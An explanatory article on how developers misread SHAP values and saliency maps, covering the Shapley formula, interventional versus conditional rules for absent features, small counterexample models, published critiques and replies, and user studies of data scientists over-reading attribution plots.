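# How developers misread SHAP values and saliency maps, and how to measure it

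## Feature-importance scores and what it means to misread them

People use feature-importance scores to explain the output of a machine-learning model. Each score represents how much one input contributed to that output. The two best-known kinds are SHAP values, used mostly for tabular data, and saliency maps, used mostly for images and text. Developers (here, anyone who builds, debugs or evaluates machine-learning models, including data scientists) use both, and they often draw conclusions that the scores cannot support.

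A bank might use a model to score loan applicants. A model here is a program whose rules come from past cases rather than from a programmer. The bank runs a training procedure on the records of former borrowers to produce a formula, possibly a huge one, that uses facts about a new applicant to estimate whether that person will repay. These facts, such as income, age, account balance and late payments, are the features. The estimate is the prediction. In this example, it is a score from 0 to 100, and the bank lends at 50 or above.

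If the formula were a short list of points, anyone could see where a score came from. But many models, such as a neural network or a few hundred decision trees added together, return a 42 through too many steps for a person to follow. A post-hoc explanation is a simpler account of a finished model, produced by a separate procedure that probes it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer models that people can read directly wherever such models will do the job, but they point out that many modern models have no known readable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

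A local explanation describes one prediction, such as why this applicant got 42. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many predictions, such as what scores depend on across all applicants. The two can differ a good deal. Late payments may account for most of one refusal but matter little overall because few applicants have any.

### SHAP values and saliency maps

SHAP and saliency maps both assign each input feature, word or pixel an attribution score, a number for its part in the model's output.

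SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The calculation needs a baseline, meaning the reference input or background data against which it measures everything else. For the bank this could be a sample of past applicants, whose average score is, say, 60. Our applicant got 42, so there is a gap of 18 points to account for. SHAP divides that gap among the features by a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a game among its players. The result might look like this (the figures are invented):

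| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | −14 |
| Account balance | $1,200 | −8 |
| Income | $52,000 | +5 |
| Age | 41 | −1 |

The four SHAP values add up to −18, which is the whole gap. Developers usually see them as a bar chart, and they can average the sizes of the bars over many applicants to rank features globally. According to *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), SHAP was among the earliest techniques to offer both local and global explanations. Researchers had already applied Shapley's rule to models, but it became widely used only after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a unified version in 2017.

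A saliency map overlays an image or text with the attribution scores of its pixels or words, usually shown as colour. If the bank also gave the model a written statement from each applicant, a saliency map could shade the words that counted most towards the score. Many saliency methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel or word. The viewer sees bright and dark patches instead of a bar chart, and takes them in at a glance.

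### What developers do with the scores

The most detailed account of everyday use is *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), for which Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model and seldom to the people its decisions affected. Feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form.

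Debugging was the leading use. One company had models that detected facial expressions in videos of drivers, and its engineers used heatmaps (another name for saliency maps) to check whether each model depended on the right part of the face. The smile detector correctly depended on the mouth, but the engineers found that the raised-cheek detector wrongly did too. This happened because people who smile also raise their cheeks. Others hoped for help with feature selection; one data scientist with 60 features wondered whether five would work as well. Shapley values also informed deployment decisions. At lenders that one of the interviewed firms advised, risk analysts reviewed the values before launch to make sure that the model used the features a human would use. Customer-support staff at the same lenders could use the values to tell people what had gone into a decision, in sentences such as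 "55% of the decision was decided by your age".

Developers face outside demand for that last use, reporting to others. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, several of them in banking. The head of AI at one bank described sales representatives who wanted to know why the model had turned a customer down, and above all how to turn a declined loan into an accepted one. The EU's AI Act adds to this demand, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant provisions. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output, a duty that applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. A refused loan applicant also has, in certain circumstances, a right to a clear and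 meaningful explanation.

Newer surveys suggest that practice has changed little since 2019. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations, about seven in ten of them academics. Feature attribution was again the most widely used class of method (70.6%), and 52.9% named debugging among their goals. The group was small and self-selected, so these percentages are rough. Research interest has meanwhile shifted elsewhere. The same team used a language model to classify 617 conference papers on explainability, and only 18% were mainly about attribution or saliency. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language processing. They used SHAP-based methods widely, but only four thought their explanation methods met their goals.

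### Reading errors and over-reading

An explanation's scope is the set of questions that can be answered from the information it contains. The table above shows which feature moved this applicant's score furthest from the average, and in which direction. Readers cannot tell from it what the score would be with a different account balance or whether late payments matter most for other applicants, let alone whether late payments cause people to default.

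A reading error is a wrong answer about something the explanation shows. Suppose a developer reports that an applicant's income lowered the score, when income has a SHAP value of +5. A colleague with the same table can quickly correct the mistake.

Over-reading means drawing a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. Suppose the developer sees −8 beside the account balance and tells the sales representative that the applicant will score higher with more savings. That may be true, but the −8 describes only the applicant's current balance relative to the baseline. It doesn't show what the model would output at $5,000, and in a complicated model the score could fall before it rises as the balance grows from $1,200 to $5,000. A colleague who checks the claim against the table will find nothing that contradicts it, which is a large part of why reviewers miss over-reading.

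In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. All nine correctly read from a SHAP chart which features counted most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four of them then used the same bars to predict how the score would move if a feature changed, which the chart does not show. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". To catch this mistake, a test needs out-of-scope questions, whose correct answer is "cannot tell from this explanation".

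The two kinds of misreading do not increase together, and one may even increase as the other decreases. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 online participants four types of explanation and asked them to judge one statement about what each explanation conveyed and one about what it left open. Feature importance was among the types whose content participants understood best, and among those they over-read most. Participants who over-read were also more confident than those who saw the limits. Many people who go on to misuse a chart would therefore pass a test made up only of questions the chart can answer. The participants were members of the public looking at very simple models, so the figures may not apply to professionals, though Hong and colleagues (2020) cited evidence that data scientists over-trust interpretability tools too.

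### When the explanation itself is wrong

A third problem is that the explanation itself can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the model it is supposed to describe. Suppose the bank's model does not use age, but the chart shows a long bar for it. A developer could read that chart correctly, stay within its scope, and still come away with a false belief about the model that more training in chart reading would not prevent.

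An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every possible combination of features, which means 16 combinations for four features but more than a billion for thirty. Software therefore often estimates the values from a sample, and the estimation error can make them unfaithful to the model. Seemingly harmless choices about how to represent the data can also make them unfaithful. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes experiments in which sorting ages into brackets was enough to reduce the apparent importance of age. A lender could do this on purpose to hide how much its model relies on age.

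Some cases are harder to classify as either a flawed explanation or a flawed reading. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects constructed models for which the exact SHAP values mislead about which features matter to the prediction. The values match the definition, and someone who takes "not zero" to mean "the prediction depends on this feature" is assuming something that isn't part of it. But the name "feature importance" more or less invites that assumption, so it seems better to admit that the boundary is unclear than to force each case into one category.

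When people in a study misunderstand a model after seeing a post-hoc explanation, the fault may lie with them or with the explanation, as Xuan and colleagues noted in 2023. They therefore used only inherently transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, so that the explanations were sure to be faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) simulated both the data and the classifier, so the researchers knew the true explanation and could show 200 participants versions of it with exact degrees of error. Working developers can rarely do either. Nearly a quarter of the respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' study had not evaluated faithfulness at all or had assumed it based on their expectations.

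### Four things that studies measure

Researchers studying whether an explanation helps people understand have measured at least four different things. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines each separately, and the definitions are easy to apply to the bank.

Understanding the explanation means reading the chart correctly, which here means knowing that income raised this score by 5 points and that the chart doesn't show what more savings would do. Reading errors and over-reading are failures of this kind of understanding. Understanding the model means having correct beliefs about how the scoring formula behaves. A common test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. *CoAX* (2026) uses this test and treats a close match between the person's estimate and the model's output as a sign of good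 understanding. Trust is confidence in the system's competence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Task performance is how well people do their job with the model's help, which for a loan officer means lending to those who will repay.

Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. A developer who correctly reads an unfaithful chart understands the explanation but misunderstands the model. An experienced loan officer may predict the model's scores fairly well without looking at the chart, because the officer and the model have learned the same regularities in lending. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) notes that prediction accuracy may reflect intuition about the subject as much as knowledge of the model. Its experiment therefore added questions about how the model works and where it performs poorly.

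Self-report is an even weaker proxy. People who have never had to use an explanation have little basis for rating how well they understand it, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that such ratings fell after people took a test of their understanding. Trust studies still rely heavily on self-report. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust mainly by questionnaire.

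One measure of an explanation can be a poor predictor of another. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online crowd workers photographs of meals and the output of a simulated AI that judged their fat content. Some participants had to guess what the AI would decide, while others judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. Each group saw two styles of explanation, one based on similar example meals and the other on a list of recognised ingredients. The participants who guessed the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the examples. Those who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at spotting the AI's errors when they had the examples. A designer who ran only the guessing task would have been wrong about which explanations people prefer when making decisions, and one who asked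 those decision-makers only about preference would have been wrong about which explanations help them catch errors.

Neither style of explanation in that experiment was an attribution score, and the participants were not specialists. Later work partly addresses both limitations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, decide 3,735 cases with one of eight variants of Shapley values or with no explanation. No variant reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but with three of the eight, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about one and a half times what they were without an explanation.

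The experiment cannot establish that the analysts misread the charts. The researchers recorded decisions, time, confidence and whether each explanation seemed clear, but they did not ask the analysts questions with right and wrong answers about the bars. The analysts may have misread the bars, or they may have read them correctly and learned nothing beyond what they already knew from the model's score.

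## What a SHAP value says and what it cannot say

A SHAP value is an average of differences between model outputs. For a model that scores applicants, the calculation adds an applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The SHAP value of late payments is the average change when the late-payments feature is added.

A smaller version of the bank's model uses only late payments and account balance (the figures are again invented). Its average score is 60. Given only this applicant's late payments, the expected score is 50. Given only the balance, it is 56, and given both, it is the actual score of 42. If late payments are added first, they lower the expected score by 10, from 60 to 50. If they are added second, they lower it by 14, from 56 to 42. Their SHAP value is the average of these two changes, −12. The balance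 gets the average of −4 and −8, which is −6. The order matters because this model penalises a low balance more heavily when the applicant has also paid late.

### The formula

For a model with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

S is any group of features that excludes i, and Σ means summing over all such groups, including the empty one. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are available. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is therefore the change in expected output when feature i is added to S.

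The weight w(S) is the share of orderings in which the members of S, and no other features, come before i. |S| is the number of features in S, and 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The bank's full model has four features, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Late payments come first in 6 of these orderings, so the empty group has a weight of 6/24, or 1/4. Only 2 orderings begin with income followed by late payments, so the group that contains just income has a weight of 2/24, or 1/12.

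In every ordering, the steps lead from v of the empty group, known as the base value, to v of all the features, which is the prediction itself. Each ordering's steps add up to the same gap, and so do the averages:

prediction = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

For the applicant in the bank's chart, 42 = 60 − 14 − 8 + 5 − 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this rule local accuracy. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy it together with two other conditions. The first is that missing features get a value of zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that feature's value must not fall.

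Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argued in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem, which people often cite as a reason to prefer SHAP, settles little in practice because the proof does not specify v. They found that several definitions of v already used by researchers gave very different results.

### Two rules for absent features

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to substitute values for the features outside S. Two rules for choosing these values are common.

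Suppose S contains only age and the applicant is 22. Under the interventional rule, the software changes the age of every past applicant in the background data to 22, leaves their other features unchanged, runs the model and averages the outputs. The conditional rule averages the model's outputs over only the past applicants whose recorded age is 22.

Overwriting produces people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's outputs for them enter the average. Selecting avoids that, but it lets age stand in for everything that tends to go with being 22, such as a lower income. The two rules agree only when the features are statistically independent of one another, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out. (Some authors write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.)

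The conditional rule is also hard to compute, because few past applicants match the current one exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi worked out the extreme case, in which nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's feature values. Whichever feature is added first is then enough to identify the applicant, so it is credited with the whole gap. Averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Software has to smooth or model the data to avoid this, and the SHAP values then depend on the method it uses.

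Developers may not know which rule produced their SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule but suggested estimating it as if the features were independent, which amounts to the interventional rule. KernelSHAP, their estimation method for any kind of model, does this. According to its documentation, the SHAP Python package uses the interventional rule by default for models built from decision trees if the developer supplies background data. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it, which is closer to the conditional rule. Two developers can therefore get different SHAP values for the same prediction of the same model without either deliberately choosing a rule.

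Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, compared the two tree settings on models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Although several of the 13 features overlapped heavily, the two settings ranked the features almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.989 or more. The sizes of individual values could still differ visibly. The choice of setting therefore probably matters little to anyone who only wants a ranking, at least on data like theirs.

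### Units and global rankings

SHAP values have the same units as the output that the software explains, such as points for the bank's score. For classifiers built with the tree-based libraries XGBoost and LightGBM, the SHAP package explains log-odds by default. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% corresponds to 0 and 98% to about 3.9. For random forests from the scikit-learn library, the package explains probabilities.

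A bar of 0.4 on a random forest's chart therefore means 40 percentage points. On an XGBoost chart it means 0.4 log-odds, which adds about 10 percentage points for someone who would otherwise be at 50% and less than one point for someone at 98%. To get a probability, a developer has to add the base value and all the SHAP values and then convert the total, rather than convert each bar separately. The package can also explain probabilities for such models directly, but only under the interventional rule.

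Percentages of a decision, like those in the customer-support sentences that Bhatt and colleagues found, are also ambiguous because they depend on which total is used. Late payments account for 78% of the applicant's shortfall from the average (14 of 18 points), but 50% of the total of the four bars when their signs are ignored (14 of 28 points), and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

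A global ranking averages each feature's absolute SHAP values, so it can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a late-payments feature lowers the score of one applicant in twenty by 38 points and raises everyone else's by 2. Its average absolute value is 3.8. A feature that moves every applicant's score by 5 points, some up and some down, ranks higher, although the late-payments feature has a far larger effect on applicants who have paid late.

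Many developers drop the features at the bottom of the ranking. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved that a very low average does not make this safe. In their counterexample, the model has two features and all the data points lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every point of the ring, yet the model's output clearly depends on it. This is possible because the interventional rule also runs the model on feature combinations off the ring, and the researchers chose the outputs there so that the contributions cancel.

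They built that function on purpose, so it does not show how often a trained model behaves this way. A developer can easily fix the problem by first shuffling each column of the data separately, so that the average also covers unusual combinations of feature values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a small value then justifies dropping the feature, for KernelSHAP as well as exact SHAP values.

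### Three small models

The following models are small enough that we can calculate their exact SHAP values by hand. Each is a counterexample to an inference that seems natural when reading a real chart.

**One feature, two models.** A feature has three equally likely levels. Model A's output falls as the level rises, and model B's output rises.

| Level | Output of A | SHAP value in A | Output of B | SHAP value in B |
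|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | +23.3 | 10 | −16.7 |
| Mid | 20 | −6.7 | 20 | −6.7 |
| High | 10 | −16.7 | 50 | +23.3 |

Both models have an average output of 26.7. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus that average, so someone at mid gets −6.7 from either model. If that person moves up to high, the output falls by 10 in model A and rises by 30 in model B. The explanation for the person at mid has the same prediction, base value and bar in both models, so even a skilled reader cannot tell from it which way the output will go.

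The full table shows it. A developer can get something similar from a scatter plot of SHAP values against feature values for many people, but that plot is a different and much larger explanation than the bars for one prediction.

Suppose a model has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its average output, the base value, is 0.25. When both inputs are 1, revealing the first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each input's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, which is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. The two values add up to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the base value.

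Yet switching either input to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so someone who expected it to fall by 0.375 would be badly wrong. The mismatch can also go the other way. When both inputs are 0, each has a SHAP value of −0.125, but switching just one of them to 1 does not change the output.

In this example, a model's output equals its first input, x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The data also contain x₂, an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores. The base value is 0.5, and when both inputs are 1, the output is 1.

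Under the interventional rule, overwriting x₂ never changes the output, so its SHAP value is 0 and x₁ gets the whole 0.5. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so whichever input comes first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets 0.25. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a similar example in which the second input is an imperfect copy of the first, and again only the conditional rule gives a nonzero SHAP value to the input that the model ignores.

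The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. They left out body mass index, and the interventional rule assigned it zero, but the conditional rule assigned it a nonzero value because it is correlated with waist size and other features in the model. In a diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but the conditional rule assigned nonzero values to them too.

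### Readings that do not follow

The bank's chart shows only that late payments account for 14 points of the shortfall, relative to this sample of past applicants and under this rule for absent features. The table lists six further conclusions that a SHAP value does not support.

| Invalid reading | How it might sound at the bank | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | "The balance counted against her, so a higher one would help." | Models A and B give the same value at mid but respond in opposite directions. |
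| Size of the effect of a change | "Without the late payments she would gain 14 points." | An input with a value of 0.375 can change the output by 1. |
| "Used" | "Age has a bar, so the model looks at age." | Under the conditional rule, an ignored copy gets 0.25. |
| "Unused" | "Postcode is at zero, so the model ignores it." | A feature can sit at a point where its effect happens to match the average. |
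| Cause in the world | "Late payments make people default." | The values describe a model, which may rely on mere correlations. |
| Importance for other cases | "Late payments are what this model cares about." | The same bit gets 0.375 in one case and −0.125 in another. |

A feature can also have a SHAP value of 0 when the model does use it. Suppose a third model outputs 10, 20 and 30 at the three levels. Someone at the mid level gets a SHAP value of 0, although moving one level up or down changes the output by 10. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average. Anyone with an average income therefore gets a SHAP value of 0 for income, however large its coefficient.

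A SHAP value of 0 can also mislead a developer who checks for discrimination. In the copy example, x₂ might be a protected characteristic and x₁ a harmless-looking proxy for it. The interventional value of x₂ is 0 because the model doesn't use x₂, but the model's output still tracks x₂ perfectly through x₁.

Critics of SHAP treat such zeros as a flaw in the method itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a relevant feature has an exact Shapley value of 0. One objection is that Shapley values and this kind of relevance measure different things. A sequel, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), replies that some features with a value of 0 are crucial to the prediction, and that earlier advocates had justified Shapley values as a way to reveal influence. This is a fair criticism of how people have promoted the method, but the examples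 would not mislead a developer who reads a zero as "no net departure from the average".

Reading SHAP values as causal effects is a separate mistake, and would be one even if SHAP described the model perfectly. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, demonstrated this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP package's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every feature.

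They trained an XGBoost model and plotted its SHAP values. Customers who reported more bugs appeared more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely. But customers who need the product use it more and find more bugs, and they are also more likely to report those bugs and to renew. The model's features did not include this need. Discounts slightly increase renewals in the simulation, but they appeared to reduce them because sales staff offered the largest discounts to the customers who were least interested.

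Advertising had no effect in the simulation either, yet it was among the three most important features in the SHAP ranking. The model used it as a summary of two features that do affect renewals, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. Dillon and colleagues note that nothing about this finding looks odd, so a company might have raised its advertising budget and discovered the mistake only when renewals did not increase. The SHAP plot did match the true effect for one feature, the state of the economy, because in the simulation the economy was unrelated to everything else that drives renewals.

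The word "interventional" can encourage causal readings. It comes from the theory of causation, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses that theory to argue that the interventional rule is the right way to drop a feature. But the intervention is on the model's inputs, so typing a different number of bug reports into a spreadsheet changes the model's prediction without changing the customer.

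The conditional rule can also mislead about causes. If a school admits people for either talent or connections, its well-connected pupils will tend to be less talented than the others, even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population. This is called collider bias. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how it can produce spurious associations in conditional Shapley values, which always weigh a feature together with others. Its proposed remedy requires knowledge of what causes what, which cannot be calculated from the model alone.

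### The case against Shapley values

The fullest general critique is by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that Shapley values have mathematical properties people would not want in an explanation, and do not serve the purposes people want explanations for.

The mathematical part begins with the choice between the two rules, which they call a catch-22. Under the conditional rule, the values depend on which features the developer counts as separate. If someone adds to the two-bit model a third input that is an exact copy of the second, the model's outputs stay the same for every case that can occur. But when all inputs are 1, their formulas raise the first input's value from 0.375 to 0.417. The second input and its copy get 0.167 each, which together is still less than 0.375. If the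 second input were a sensitive characteristic and the copy an innocent-looking proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures, depending on whether the auditors had included the proxy.

The interventional rule avoids this problem but runs the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. Overwriting the third feature almost always breaks that relationship, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this. Their models discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

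Another objection applies under either rule. The Shapley formula is unique partly because of an additivity condition, which requires the values for the sum of two games to equal the sums of their values. This condition fits additive models, in which each feature contributes separately to the output, but fits others poorly. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, if three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets a third. Yet raising the first feature by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the third by 1 adds 10.

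The equal split is defensible because setting any of the three features to 0 would make the product 0. But a person can't tell from three equal bars which feature to change.

The human part of the critique starts from research on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP explains the difference between an output and the average output, and the average may not be an outcome anyone had in mind. In the two-bit model, the average output is 0.25, which no input produces.

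People also want explanations they can act on. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input x and the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. Someone at x = 1 has an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value of x is +2. This person might see a positive value for an above-average input and try to raise x further. That would lower the output, which is highest at x = 1.

Finally, developers want to judge whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found no standard procedure for turning SHAP values into a statement about a model's behaviour, and cited evidence that data scientists rely on their own intuitions instead. They concluded that the method is "ill-suited as a general solution" for measuring feature importance, and advised against it outside narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning.

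### What SHAP's defenders reply

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied within months. They argued that each rule suits a different purpose, so developers should choose between them accordingly, and having two is not a fatal flaw. They called the interventional rule "true to the model" because it credits only the features that the model uses, and the conditional rule "true to the data" because it spreads credit over all the features that carry the same information.

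They tested the first half of this claim on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional SHAP values. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages, one after another, and measured how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave high places to some features that the model barely used.

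For the other half, they took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and tried to find those 40. They first trained a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. With this model, the conditional rule found more of the true genes than the interventional rule did. But they got comparable results by training a less sparse model and using the interventional rule, which took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional values.

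This is a good answer to the catch-22, and Padi and colleagues still used the distinction in 2026 to explain the two settings to teachers and education researchers. It is a much weaker answer to the objections about action. Both experiments used linear models, in which setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the feature's interventional SHAP value, with the sign reversed. The loan experiment was therefore almost certain to come out as it did. This match does not hold for models A and B, the two bits or the curve that peaks at x = 1, and the reply does not discuss such cases. Chen and colleagues also conceded that attribution works best when the features are independent, because the two rules agree only then.

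Other researchers accepted part of the critique and tried to repair the method. Sundararajan and Najmi had already proposed replacing the background data with a single reference case, such as one approved applicant, whose values stand in for absent features. This version gives no credit to features the model ignores, and it has its own uniqueness proof. It also makes the comparison definite, because the question becomes why this applicant scored lower than the approved one. The two-bit problem remains. If both inputs are 0 in the reference case, each gets 0.5 when both are 1, even though switching off either one changes the output by 1.

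Several of the critics also proposed remedies. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) developed a measure of what Shapley values leave out in a given case, to warn practitioners who might overestimate how much they can learn about a model from the values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), who surveyed more than a hundred works on attribution, say that researchers cannot avoid choosing assumptions and ask them to report their choice. Their ten-item checklist is meant to let readers see what an attribution was computed against.

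Better reporting would help with the "used" and "unused" readings, which depend on the rule for absent features. It cannot help with direction or size, because the completed checklist would be identical for models A and B. Later theorems show that this limit applies well beyond toy examples. A developer who wants to know how a balance of $5,000 would change an applicant's score can simply enter $5,000 and run the model again.

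## How data scientists read SHAP plots

Data scientists mostly see SHAP values in plots, and three kinds matter here. A local plot shows the SHAP values behind one prediction, as a bar chart or as a force plot, which lines up the positive and negative values end to end on either side of the prediction. A dependence plot is a scatter plot of one feature's values against its SHAP values, with one dot per person. A global plot ranks the features by their average absolute SHAP values.

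*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such plots help data scientists notice problems in a model. It compared SHAP with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. A GAM needs no post-hoc explanation, because each plotted curve shows exactly what the model does with that feature.

### A census dataset with planted faults

The researchers asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built those problems into a test. They used records from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as an analyst might do to fill in missing values. The models learned to associate age 38 with high earnings, so the plots for age had a spike at 38.

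Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received a notebook with the data, a trained model and plots from one tool, which was SHAP for five of them and the GAM for six. They also each had a printed tutorial that explained the tool and touched lightly on its mathematics. They explored the material and then answered ten questions, six of them about the built-in problems. The scoring was generous, since a participant counted as noticing a problem if the relevant answer showed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

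| Problem | What the participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
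| Outdated data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model using local plots of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 problems per person, although the counts in the table work out at 2.6. Both figures overstate what participants noticed unaided, because the questions pointed straight at the last two problems. Participants noticed the four problems hidden in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one each. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

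A participant can miss a planted fault without misreading the plot. The model had learned the spike at age 38, so a participant who reported it had read the plot correctly. The errors came afterwards, in what participants concluded from it. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the highest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This user over-read the plot, which shows how the model predicts income, not what makes people earn more. A SHAP user checked the data with a statistical test and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The check could hardly have failed, because it used the same altered ages that the model had learned from.

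Many participants also misread the plots. They did not notice that the axis ranges differed, so they misjudged how much each feature had contributed to individual predictions. Most were confused at some point by the numbers on the plots but carried on. One SHAP user admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. Only two participants more or less gave up on the tool.

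The question in the experiment that came closest to being out of scope asked the data scientists to improve the model based on 20 wrong predictions. Eight of the eleven recognised that they could not do this effectively, and it was the only question on which average confidence fell below 5. So these data scientists could see the limits of an explanation when a question drew attention to them, but they did much worse when they had to become suspicious on their own.

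### Plots with the wrong feature names

Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey with the same data, models and tools. They kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied text. Respondents came from the company's mailing lists and social media, and all rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. Each saw plots from either SHAP or the GAM. About half of each group saw the real plots. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the local and global plots so that the least influential features appeared most important and vice versa.

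GAM users answered more of the four multiple-choice questions correctly than SHAP users did. They were also more confident that they understood the plots, and they found the work less demanding. Rearranging the names made no difference to any of these results. The questions were about what a plot displayed, such as which feature ranked third, so people could answer them correctly even when the labels were wrong.

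The wrong names made respondents, especially GAM users, less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, but not less confident that the explanation was reasonable. This may have been sensible, because someone who assumes that a plot is faithful and sees absurd features at the top ought to conclude that the model is absurd. But few respondents in any group wrote that they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool, and the wrong names did not lower their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of respondents rated the model more or less ready, while 14.2% gave a neutral rating and 18.3% a low one.

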